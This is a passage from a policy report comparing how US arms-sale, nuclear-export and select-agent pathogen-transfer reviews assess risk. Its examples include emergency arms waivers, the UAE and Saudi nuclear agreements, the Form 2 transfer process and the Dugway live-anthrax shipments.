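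Emergency waivers have become much more common. The inspector general listed only three earlier uses of the Act's emergency power, in 1979, 1984 and 1990. The Biden administration used it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and for Israel in 2023. The table gives the waivers of 2025 and early 2026. Its figures come from Defense Daily's *Trump Admin Bypasses Congress To Fast Track $3 Billion In Arms Sales* for 2025, Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* for March 2026, and Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) for May.

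| Date | Buyers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Israel | Just over $3 billion |
| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Nearly $660 million |
| 19 March 2026 | Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan | At least $16.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and Emirates | $8.6 billion |

These add up to more than $28 billion, over three times the value of the 2019 package, and the true total may be higher. Meeks put a single round of waivers at more than $25 billion in *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress*, a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. The May announcements also seem to have left out Bahrain, which the Congressional Record for 12 May includes among the countries covered by the emergency. The Record also prints an upgrade report for a Bahraini sale that Congress had first heard about in 2019.

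### Too slow or too weak?

State Department officials told the inspector general that they believed congressional review was hindering arms exports, and they had some reason to think so. The law gives Congress 30 days at most, but a hold has no time limit, and the member who places it doesn't have to win a vote. One commercial sale to Israel had been in informal review since October by the time the administration overrode Meeks's hold, according to the JNS opinion article *Administration acts to arm Israel*. Informal review is supposed to take 20 to 40 days.

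A month's wait could plausibly have mattered for some of the wartime sales. The largest item from the May waivers listed in Dawn's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* is $4.01 billion to replenish Qatar's Patriot air and missile defences, and some of the bombs in the March sale to Israel came from existing stock.

But 15 or 30 days makes little difference for weapons that have yet to be built. According to Responsible Statecraft, nearly all the March announcements indicated that contractors still had to produce the arms. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center told the magazine that the purpose therefore seemed to be avoiding scrutiny rather than meeting an urgent threat. Critics object that Congress can delay a sale only while the administration chooses to let it. The administration can override a hold, declare an emergency or veto a resolution, and it has done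 all three.

The executive branch's strongest complaint is about open-ended private holds, while the critics' strongest is about emergency waivers for weapons that are years from delivery. A deadline for holds and a legal definition of an emergency would partly address both complaints.

Britain gives its legislature even less opportunity to intervene. Ministers license arms exports without notifying Parliament beforehand, then publish quarterly licensing figures and the annual report that the Export Control Act 2002 requires. Members of Parliament can criticise a licence but have no waiting period in which to stop it. But the figures include individual licences of any value, so they would cover small sales like the 4,221 in the inspector general's report.

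British courts have sometimes provided a check on arms sales that Parliament can't. On 20 June 2019, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Their licensing criteria required them to judge the risk of future violations of the laws of war, but they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had committed violations in past air strikes. The government granted no new licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia that might be used in Yemen until July 2020, when it had made that assessment and decided that the past incidents were isolated.

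## How do nuclear export reviews describe proliferation risk?

US law requires an assessment of the buyer's country before a reactor can be exported there. Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, depends at least as much on who holds the equipment as on what the equipment is. The same reactor poses a much smaller risk in Canada than in a country whose leader has talked on television about getting nuclear weapons. The buyer also mattered in a British arms export case, where the Court of Appeal faulted ministers for granting licences without assessing the buyer's past conduct.

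*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) describes three layers of review, each narrower than the one above it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs cooperation with a country. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations governs activities, such as training a foreign utility's staff. Part 110 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations governs particular exports, such as a reactor or a load of fuel.

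| Review | Subject | Who decides | Main document | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 123 agreement | A country, usually for 30 years | The President | Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement | Has 90 days to block it |
| Part 810 authorisation | An activity that shares know-how | The Secretary of Energy, if the State Department agrees | The company's application | No waiting period |
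| Part 110 licence | An item or quantity of material | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The exporter's application | Can object if the President overrides a refusal |

A company doesn't always need all three. It can transfer know-how to a country that has no agreement with the United States if the Energy Department approves.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so ordinary reactor fuel can't be used to make one. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for weapons. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either plant can serve a civilian programme for years and then supply a weapons programme, so American law treats these two technologies much more strictly than reactors.

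Reactor fuel, at 4 percent uranium-235, is closer to bomb material, at 90 percent, than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. Reaching 4 percent means removing about 825 of the other 993 atoms, and going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 167 more. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, likewise says that most of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it is fit for a reactor. Enrichment is also easier to hide than a reactor. The Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the centrifuges can fit in small or underground sites.

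### Agreements with a country

An agreement under section 123 with a country that has no nuclear weapons must include nine guarantees:

- International inspectors can check the transferred material and equipment indefinitely.
- They can also check all the country's other peaceful nuclear material.
- The country will use nothing it receives for explosives or any military purpose.
- The United States can demand its exports back if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement.
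- The country will pass nothing on without American consent.
- It will guard the material physically.
- It will get American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.
- It will get approval for the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same terms will apply to anything it produces or builds using sensitive American nuclear technology.

The last guarantee covers copying, which the arms-sale annex discusses only as something an adversary might do. If a country learned from the United States how to build an enrichment plant and then built a second one itself, the second plant would be subject to the same obligations.

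The Act doesn't require a partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing altogether. Some experts and members of Congress want that condition, which they call the "gold standard". The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine guarantees, but an exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. No agreement now in force was approved through that process, although in 2006 Congress passed a special law exempting cooperation with India from some requirements.

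The Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement is the sensitivity disclosure in this system. In it, the State Department must judge whether the inspections, other controls and promises in the agreement are adequate to prevent American help from being used for weapons. Since 1985 it has also had to compare the agreement's text with each of the nine guarantees, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A classified annex, which the department prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, summarises the relevant secret information. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and won't pose an unreasonable risk to it.

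The department that writes the assessment also negotiates the agreement, so it is reviewing its own work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the President a separate opinion, which goes to Congress with the other papers, but this opinion can be very short.

Congress has more time to read these papers than it has for an arms sale. The two foreign-affairs committees get 30 days for consultation, and the whole Congress then gets 60. Both periods count only days of "continuous session", which exclude any long recess that the two chambers have formally agreed on. A resolution is introduced automatically in each chamber, and a committee that hasn't reported it after 45 days loses control of it. This gives opponents in the House a route to a vote that they lack for arms sales. To block an agreement, they still need a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A 2012 House bill would have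 required Congress to approve some agreements, rather than letting them take effect unless Congress blocked them.

### The Emirati assessment

President Obama sent Congress an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on 21 May 2009. The State Department's unclassified assessment appears with it in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). It has five parts:

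1. The country's nuclear programme and policies
2. The kinds of cooperation the agreement allows
3. American consent, given in advance, for the Emirates to send used fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing
4. A comparison of the agreement with the legal requirements
5. The department's overall assessment and recommendations

The first part is mostly facts that an outsider could check, beginning with the nuclear treaties the Emirates had joined and the dates. It also reports a weakness in the country's inspection arrangements. The Emirates had an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. But it also had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of an inspection agreement's detailed rules while a country has very little nuclear material, and it had not accepted the newer 2005 version. The department explained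 that the new agreement addressed this by requiring the Emirates to end the protocol before the United States licensed any nuclear exports under the agreement.

This passage is much more useful than the finding in an arms-sale annex that the buyer can protect the technology, because it identifies a gap and ties the remedy to a later decision by a different agency. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would only need to check whether the protocol was still in force.

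The department also reported that the Emirates had virtually no nuclear expertise of its own. It expected the country to do as its oil industry had done, hiring foreigners at first and training local people to take over. This approach is sensible for running a power station safely, but it would also mean the transfer of knowledge continued for years after the reactors arrived. The transfer had already begun, because the previous Energy Secretary, Samuel Bodman, had authorised an American contractor, CH2M Hill, to share information and assistance under Part 810.

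The agreement's restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing went further than those in any earlier American agreement. The Emirates had announced a policy of buying fuel abroad instead of making it, and article 7 made that policy legally binding by banning enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. If the Emirates broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating, demand its exports back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The ban would outlast the agreement for as long as any of the exports remained under Emirati control.

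In the commission's two-paragraph accompanying letter, its chairman, Dale Klein, found that the agreement included everything the law required but noted that the Emirates was at an early stage of building the laws and institutions to use nuclear power safely. He reminded the President that any export under the agreement would still have to satisfy the commission on every licensing criterion.

### Authorisations to share know-how

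Part 810 mostly covers unclassified information and services, including reactor designs, operating data, training and help with making fuel. It also covers showing controlled designs to a foreign employee in an American office, so the destination of a transfer depends on the recipient's nationality as well as their location.

The Energy Department gives a general authorisation for much ordinary reactor work in listed countries. A company can begin that work without asking first but has to report it. The department bases the list mainly on which countries have section 123 agreements. A company needs a specific authorisation for work in other countries, and for enrichment or reprocessing technology in any country.

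An application for a specific authorisation identifies the company and its owners, the foreign recipient and any facility involved, and describes the technology and what the recipient will do with it. The Energy Secretary must then find that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States", and the State Department must agree. The Energy Department must also consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commerce and Defense Departments, as well as the Director of National Intelligence if the technology is going to China or Russia.

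The regulation lists the factors to weigh. Several concern the country, such as whether it has a cooperation agreement, belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections. Two others are more searching:

- How much would the help add to what the country can already do?
- Could the country get comparable help elsewhere?

The question of what a transfer would add to the recipient's capability is probably the best in any of the American systems, because a reactor manual that teaches South Korean engineers nothing new might greatly help a beginner. Officials must also consider foreign alternatives in every nuclear export review, while for an arms sale a congressional committee has to request that information. But Congress doesn't routinely receive the answers before the company starts work, and the finding is a single legal formula.

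A country list saves officials from repeatedly studying the same routine exchange with Japan. In 2025, the Commerce Department tried sorting countries into tiers for AI exports. But such lists rely on old judgments. Japan's agreement dates from 1988 and stays in force until one side ends it. A country can change a lot in that time, and general authorisation gives officials no particular reason to reassess it.

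### Licences for equipment and material

In a licence application, the exporter tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. Kerr and Nikitin list the criteria for granting a licence, most of which repeat the guarantees in the nuclear cooperation agreement: inspection, a ban on use in explosives, physical security, and consent before resale or reprocessing. The executive branch must also judge that the export won't harm American defence and security.

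Rechecking the guarantees is useful because years may pass between signing an agreement and shipping a reactor, and inspectors may find problems in that time.

Less dangerous items face fewer requirements. Exporting some reactor components requires only inspection, a promise not to use them for explosives, consent before resale and a finding that the export won't harm American security. The commission can't apply this shorter list to whole reactors, nuclear material or facilities specially designed to produce bomb-usable material. The Commerce Department handles ordinary industrial goods with a possible nuclear use.

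If the commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order, on the ground that refusing would seriously damage nonproliferation or security. Congress then gets a detailed assessment and another 60 days of continuous session to review the export. The Act lets Congress stop the export by concurrent resolution, but that power is probably unconstitutional under the *Chadha* ruling.

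### Promises that inspectors can check

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that contained American heavy water, even though it had promised to use both peacefully. In 1978, Congress passed a stricter law that required countries without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive inspections before they could get a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

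Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check a country's promise about how it will use nuclear material by measuring the material. The country declares how much it has and where, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. This works well for detecting fuel missing from a declared reactor but much less well for finding a secret plant, because a standard agreement mainly gives inspectors access to places with declared material. The discovery of weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s exposed this weakness.

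The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information about research and imports, access at shorter notice, and a way to follow up questions at undeclared sites. According to Carlson (2026), more than three-quarters of the treaty's members have accepted it, including 55 of the 65 countries that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons.

Consent rights delay a judgment about a dangerous activity until the recipient wants to do it. If a partner asks to reprocess American fuel ten years after buying it, the United States can consider the partner's record and government at that time. The Energy Secretary must publish the proposed consent, called a "subsequent arrangement", and wait at least 15 days. If the State, Energy or Defense Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation,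 the State Department must write a new assessment statement. It wrote one for a technology transfer to South Korea (U.S. Department of Energy, *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement*, 2013).

For reprocessing at newer plants, the law requires officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. This test is far more precise than the arms-sale warning about an adversary developing countermeasures, because an analyst can estimate both the time needed to detect a diversion and the time needed to build a weapon.

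Before certain transfers of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the Energy Secretary must also consult the Defense Secretary on whether the guards and barriers are good enough to prevent theft by outsiders. If there might be a genuine terrorist threat, the Defense Secretary must describe it in writing and list the improvements needed.

Consent to reprocessing can lose much of its value if the United States gives it too early. Japan had to ask each time it wanted to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, until a 1988 agreement gave it permission for 30 years. India also has advance consent, but only for new plants under international inspection, and a 2010 arrangement for two of them also gives American officials access to check physical security. If India builds more of these plants, it will need a new arrangement.

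Penalties are the weakest part of the system. The Act stops nuclear exports to a country that explodes a nuclear device or seriously violates its inspection agreement, but the President can waive the ban. The United States also has the right to demand its exports back, but it is hard to imagine it doing so with a working reactor, and knowledge cannot be returned.

### The Saudi authorisations Congress learned about late

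In February 2019 the House Oversight Committee reported on efforts within the White House to transfer nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia. In the opinion article *Saudis' nuclear endeavors benefit from US loopholes*, Renner (2019) links the investigation to the business interests of Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser.

A month later it emerged that the Energy Department had quietly approved six Part 810 authorisations for companies to share nuclear information with Saudi Arabia. The country had no section 123 agreement and was not on the general list, so each company needed specific permission. The department had previously let the public read such authorisations at its headquarters, but these companies had asked it to keep theirs private to protect commercial secrets.

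By June, seven authorisations were known. Two were granted after October 2018, when Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist living in the United States. None of this was necessarily unlawful. The authorisations permitted preliminary work, not the export of reactor equipment, and the other agencies had taken part in the review. But Congress was then debating whether Saudi Arabia should get any nuclear cooperation, and members didn't know that some had already begun.

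Companies have legitimate secrets, such as details of a reactor design or the price of a bid, but these are no reason to hide an authorisation's existence, destination country or general subject from the committees overseeing the policy.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the wider Saudi negotiations in 2020. It found that they had stalled over the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment and reprocessing. It couldn't establish whether the State and Energy Departments had kept congressional committees properly informed, and the departments gave it too little information to confirm each agency's role in the talks. It recommended that the State Department commit to regular, substantive briefings, and suggested that Congress consider requiring them by law, for instance every quarter.

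Since 2008 the law had required the President to keep the two foreign-affairs committees "fully and currently informed" of initiatives and negotiations for nuclear agreements. The auditors' difficulty shows how weak that requirement is without a deadline for reporting. The requirement also refers to agreements, so an administration could read it as excluding individual Part 810 authorisations.

### Faster reviews

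In May 2025, President Trump ordered the government to pursue at least 20 new cooperation agreements and to decide Part 810 applications more quickly. PBS reported that a later document sent to Congress repeated the goal of 20 agreements. In 2024, Congress had already told the Energy Department to look for factors besides section 123 agreements that could put a country on the general list.

The best argument for fast reviews is that a buyer may go to Russia or China instead. The United States would then lose the sale and its consent rights, which can last for decades. An American company bidding for a reactor contract can explain little of its design to the customer while it waits for permission.

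Speeding up the review of agreements would save less time. According to Kerr and Nikitin's dates, Singapore's agreement took effect about four and a half months after signing, Thailand's after about six months and the Philippines' after less than eight. The Saudi negotiations took more than a decade, mainly because the two sides disagreed about enrichment and inspections. An administration can shorten such talks by dropping its conditions, but that also changes the substance of the review.

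New agreements may also reduce scrutiny of later technology transfers. The Energy Department bases its general list mainly on these agreements, so each new one could let companies share more know-how without a specific authorisation. An agreement also doesn't guarantee any business. The Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since that country's 2008 agreement, which the Bush administration promoted partly as a way to win such sales.

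### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The American and Saudi energy ministers completed a 30-year nuclear agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as the legal basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars. Salem's *Wright cites ‘strong non-proliferation protocols’ in Saudi 123 agreement before Congress* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright also defended its protections against proliferation.

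Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol. A law passed for the 2020 fiscal year bars the President from sending Congress an assessment statement for such a country unless he first explains in a report why the agreement would serve American security, then waits 90 days. The congressional review can't begin without the statement, as Just Security pointed out, so barring the statement also holds up the review. The administration submitted its report around 24 November 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The law therefore made the administration write a report and give some notice, but didn't change the terms of the agreement.

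The two governments negotiated their own inspection arrangement in place of the protocol, and the IAEA would carry out the inspections. Inspectors could visit "covered sites", where the joint work takes place, on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would also give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any cooperation starts.

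These do add to the standard rules, but they apply where a secret programme is least likely to be. The arrangement doesn't appear to let inspectors demand access to an undeclared site elsewhere in the country. FDD counts 51 countries with both an American agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only two with just the agreement.

The agreement could also lead to enrichment on Saudi soil, which Saudi Arabia has long wanted. In 2019 its energy minister spoke of going "for the full cycle", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree in writing to enrichment up to 5 percent, and after a second study, up to 20 percent. The agreement doesn't set out terms for the "black box" plant described in press reports, which Americans would run without letting Saudi staff see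 the technology. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

The assessment statement covers all nine guarantees and includes unfavorable information. The State Department acknowledged the crown prince's statements that Saudi Arabia would follow Iran if Iran built a bomb. It reported that the country lacks comprehensive export controls and had declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site. According to a memo from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, the department also conceded that the Additional Protocol would give inspectors more confidence that nothing was hidden.

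The department weighed the crown prince's threat against later Saudi promises of peaceful use, and concluded that the agreement "contains strong nonproliferation terms". FDD objects that the department didn't examine whether Turkey, Egypt or the Emirates would now want enrichment too. The omission is serious in the Emirati case because in 2009 the United States assured the Emirates that their terms would be no less favourable than those for any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. A concession to Saudi Arabia could therefore give the Emirates grounds to renegotiate their own ban on enrichment.

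Some of the most important terms may not be in the public papers. Two side letters are classified and may cover enrichment. In a statement from his office (2026), Congressman Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who had read the classified portion, described a blank page labelled "to be filled in later". He argued that the administration had therefore failed to submit the whole agreement, which the law requires. President Trump has insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that this was still his position when Congress received the agreement, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

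The papers went to Congress on 24 August. Ninety calendar days would have ended in late November, but on 3 December *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, still predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month. The timing matters because the count restarts if Congress adjourns for good before the ninety days are complete, and Democrats will control both chambers in January.

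Even after the agreement takes effect, Congress could pass a law, subject to a veto, restricting the licences that follow. In 1985, for example, Congress approved an agreement with China but barred export licences until the President certified that China would use the goods peacefully and submitted a report on China's nonproliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress also suspended cooperation. President Clinton didn't make the certification until January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March.

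## How do the select-agent rules describe a pathogen being transferred?

An American laboratory that wants a dangerous pathogen from another laboratory has to fill in a federal form. The form mostly records who is sending what to whom, because regulators already assessed the pathogen's danger when they listed it and have already checked the receiving laboratory and its staff. The laboratory doesn't have to explain why the pathogen is dangerous.

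The select-agent rules judge a pathogen's hazard in advance by putting it on a list, which makes routine transfers quick. This works well as long as the list is right and the package contains what the sender thinks it does. In nuclear reviews, by contrast, the State Department writes a new assessment for each partner country.

### Origins of the rules

In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by post from a supplier of microbe samples, after claiming to run a laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because having the bacteria wasn't a crime. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Under the department's rule of October 1996, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) reprints in part, a person who lied on a registration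 or transfer form could go to prison for up to five years.

The 1996 rules covered shipments, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it could stay outside them. In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory. Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in 2002, and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) extended the controls to keeping and using the agents.

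### The list and the laboratories

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Department of Agriculture has judged could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The HHS list has 36 entries for threats to people and 8 for threats to both people and animals, according to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for animal diseases, in *9 CFR Part 121*, and for plant diseases.

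Besides organisms, the list covers genetic material that could produce a listed virus in infectious form, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. HHS can exclude a weakened strain if a laboratory submits evidence that the strain poses no severe threat. If anyone later restores the strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply to it again.

A laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it can possess, use or transfer a select agent. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one location. The laboratory must appoint an on-site responsible official to make sure it follows the rules. It must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Inspectors can arrive without warning.

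Everyone with access to an agent needs federal approval, given after a security risk assessment that the FBI carries out for the Attorney General. The FBI mainly checks for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal record, and for suspected links to terrorism or a foreign power. Access includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so a person with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it.

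Thirteen of the 44 entries on the HHS list, including those for anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, are in the top tier, called Tier 1. A background check can miss a scientist who becomes dangerous later, so laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. These laboratories must also have at least three security barriers, and guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm unless the barriers can delay an intruder for longer.

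An inspector can count barriers and time a response, so these requirements are much easier to check than the protection finding in an arms-sale annex.

The laboratory's biosafety plan contains the main written description of a pathogen's hazards. The plan must cover the dangerous characteristics of each agent on the registration and the risks of the procedures staff will use. Regulators see the plan when the laboratory registers or renews its registration, or when they ask for it, but not each time the laboratory receives an agent.

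### The transfer form

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins*, known as Form 2, has 33 numbered blocks. The government estimates that completing it takes an hour and a half on average.

| Blocks | Completed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Recipient | The receiving institution and the scientist responsible |
| 3–11 | Recipient | The sender's name, address, responsible official and contact details |
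| 12 | Recipient | Whether the agent turned up in a diagnostic sample, such as one from a patient |
| 13 | Recipient | Whether the agent came from a restricted experiment |
| 14 | Recipient | The agents requested, and the total amount of any toxin |
| 15–16 | Recipient | Any cancellation, and the carrier or the person delivering by hand |
| 17–18 | Sender | The agents shipped and their "characterization" |
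| 19–21 | Sender | Number of items, physical form, and total volume or weight |
| 22–24 | Sender | Whom the sender told to expect the shipment, when and how |
| 25–29 | Sender | Who packed it, number of packages, date, packaging and tracking number |
| 30–31 | Recipient | Who received the shipment and when |
| 32–33 | Recipient | Whether the contents matched and the packaging met the rules |

The recipient starts the process by sending the first 16 blocks of the transfer form to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department. Officials can approve the transfer only if the recipient's registration covers that agent. The sender must usually be registered too, although a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample can send it on without registering. An approval lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if any fact it was based on changes.

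The sender then packs the agent, completes its blocks of the form, puts one copy in the package, and sends another to the agency. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins APHIS/CDC Form 2 Instructions* define the person who received the package as the one who opens it under suitable containment and checks the contents, not someone who only signs for it at the loading dock. The recipient has two business days to return the last four blocks. Each of the three signatures carries a warning that a knowingly false statement is a crime.

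If a package is more than 48 hours late, or so badly damaged that the agent may have escaped, the recipient must tell the agency immediately. Any laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must also alert the police, even if it has already recovered the agent, and then file Form 3 within seven days. The form identifies the agent and estimates how much is missing, when it disappeared and from where. After a release, the laboratory must also describe the hazards, which the rules do not require before a shipment.

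Only two blocks on Form 2 come close to describing the agent's hazard. Block 13 covers restricted experiments, which are three kinds of work that need HHS approval in advance, such as deliberately making an agent resistant to a drug that controls it. The recipient just copies the description from the approval letter. Block 18 is titled "Characterization of agent", but the instructions only require the strain's name, if the sender knows it.

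This leaves a gap for altered pathogens. If a laboratory changed a listed virus so that it spread more easily, the virus would keep its listed name, and none of the three restricted experiments specifically covers that kind of change. The form could then look the same as one for the natural virus unless the sender chose to mention the change.

Form 2 also has no block for the purpose of the transfer. Regulators know roughly what the recipient does, because its registration covers particular activities, but they don't learn why it wants this sample. That is probably sensible for routine exchanges. Laboratories working on vaccines need to share samples, and if they had to justify every transfer, they would soon copy the same paragraph from form to form, as the drafters of arms-sale annexes do.

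### Sending a pathogen abroad

A foreign laboratory normally has no American registration, and the FBI hasn't checked its staff. The exporter instead needs a Commerce Department licence, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*. Imports do require Form 2, because the recipient is in the United States.

The department's Commerce Control List sets out the dual-use goods and technology that may need an export licence and the reasons for controlling them. It covers pathogens, toxins, and equipment that could help produce them in bulk. An applicant has to name the foreign recipient and explain how it will use the goods. Officials consider whether the export could contribute to a biological weapon, as well as the recipient country's record and the assurances offered. A licence application therefore covers the purpose and the destination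 country, which matter little in a domestic transfer.

The biological entries largely follow lists agreed by the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 countries and the European Union. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from materials bought through ordinary trade. Members agree on what to control, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the commitments are not legally binding. Because members share these standards, Commerce stopped requiring this licence in 2023 for some pathogens and toxins going to other members.

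Members also tell each other about exports they refuse and promise to consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down. This makes it harder for a refused buyer to find another supplier within the group, but not outside it, where suppliers include China and Russia.

No international agency inspects biological laboratories as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and measuring the material would do little to detect theft. Bacteria reproduce, so a thief needs only a trace, and the vial can look untouched afterwards.

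### Live anthrax recorded as dead

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a shipment from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. The shipment should have contained only dead spores, which other laboratories used to develop defences against biological weapons.

Dugway had produced 86 batches of supposedly dead anthrax since 2004. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) describes how staff tested each batch and issued a "death certificate" for it. They used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches still in stock and found live spores in 17.

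The Government Accountability Office's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) puts the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. U.S. Forces Korea reported in July 2015 that the concentrations were very low and that nobody caught anthrax.

Nobody had to fill in Form 2 for these shipments, because the select-agent rules excluded dead agents, as they still do. Once Dugway had certified a batch as dead, it could send samples to unregistered laboratories without asking anyone. This probably also made the shipments harder to trace. In July the Pentagon knew of 86 recipients and expected to find more, because some had passed samples on, and by December the count had risen to 194.

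A claim that something is harmless therefore needs at least as much checking as a description of its dangers, because the claim can exempt it from the rules altogether. The same could be true of a developer's claim that safeguards make an AI model safe to release. Dugway had tested its claim, but nobody had properly established that the test could detect a few surviving spores.

In July 2015, Pentagon reviewers blamed the anthrax errors on ineffective irradiation and inadequate testing, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. The Army's own investigators found a wider set of problems. Military laboratories used different methods to kill anthrax and to check that it was dead, none of them standard or scientifically validated. Inspectors came every two or three years and looked at written procedures and the condition of the rooms, but not at how staff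 produced the batches. Some Dugway employees had manipulated or carelessly filled in the "death certificates", which certified that the anthrax was dead.

Dugway's own records showed that irradiation had failed 20 percent of the time, and the laboratory had faced federal enforcement action in 2007 for shipping live anthrax after a different treatment (Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016)). Despite these warnings, the Army investigators concluded that no single failure had caused the shipments. They couldn't rule out that some spores had recovered from radiation damage, but they identified twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable.

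The investigators also objected to the rule itself because no practical test can prove that a whole batch is dead. Suppose ten live spores are randomly distributed in a batch and a technician tests 5 percent of it. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Testing more of the batch lowers that chance, but only testing all of it can rule out live spores, and that leaves nothing to ship. The investigators suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone.

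Since January 2017, regulators have required stricter evidence before a laboratory can treat an agent as dead. The laboratory generally needs both data showing that its method of killing the agent works and a test of the resulting material. The lead scientist must sign a certificate giving the method and the date, and the laboratory must include a copy with any shipment. If the method fails, the responsible official must investigate, and tell the regulators if the cause is unclear or the material has already moved elsewhere.

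The certificate names a person and a test method that the recipient can question, which is an improvement. But the rule still defines a successful test as one showing that the material is free of *all* live agent, a standard the Army had called statistically unattainable. Officials also don't approve each certificate before the material leaves, so the overseer still relies on the sender's judgment.

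Federal News Network reported that the Army barred Dugway from producing anthrax for outside organisations and planned its first central system for tracking requests for dangerous agents. By March 2018 the Defense Department had carried out 18 of the investigation's 35 recommendations. The Government Accountability Office found that the department had no way of measuring whether any of them were working.

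### Names, sequences and functions

A list of names is easy to apply. A shipping clerk with no training in biology can check whether a virus is on it, and two clerks will nearly always get the same answer. But a list covers only what somebody has thought to put on it. The virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic isn't a select agent, although certain hybrids of it with the earlier SARS virus have been on the list since November 2021. Leaving the virus off may well be reasonable, since hospitals everywhere were soon handling it. Still, absence from the list is poor evidence that an organism is safe, especially if someone has just engineered it.

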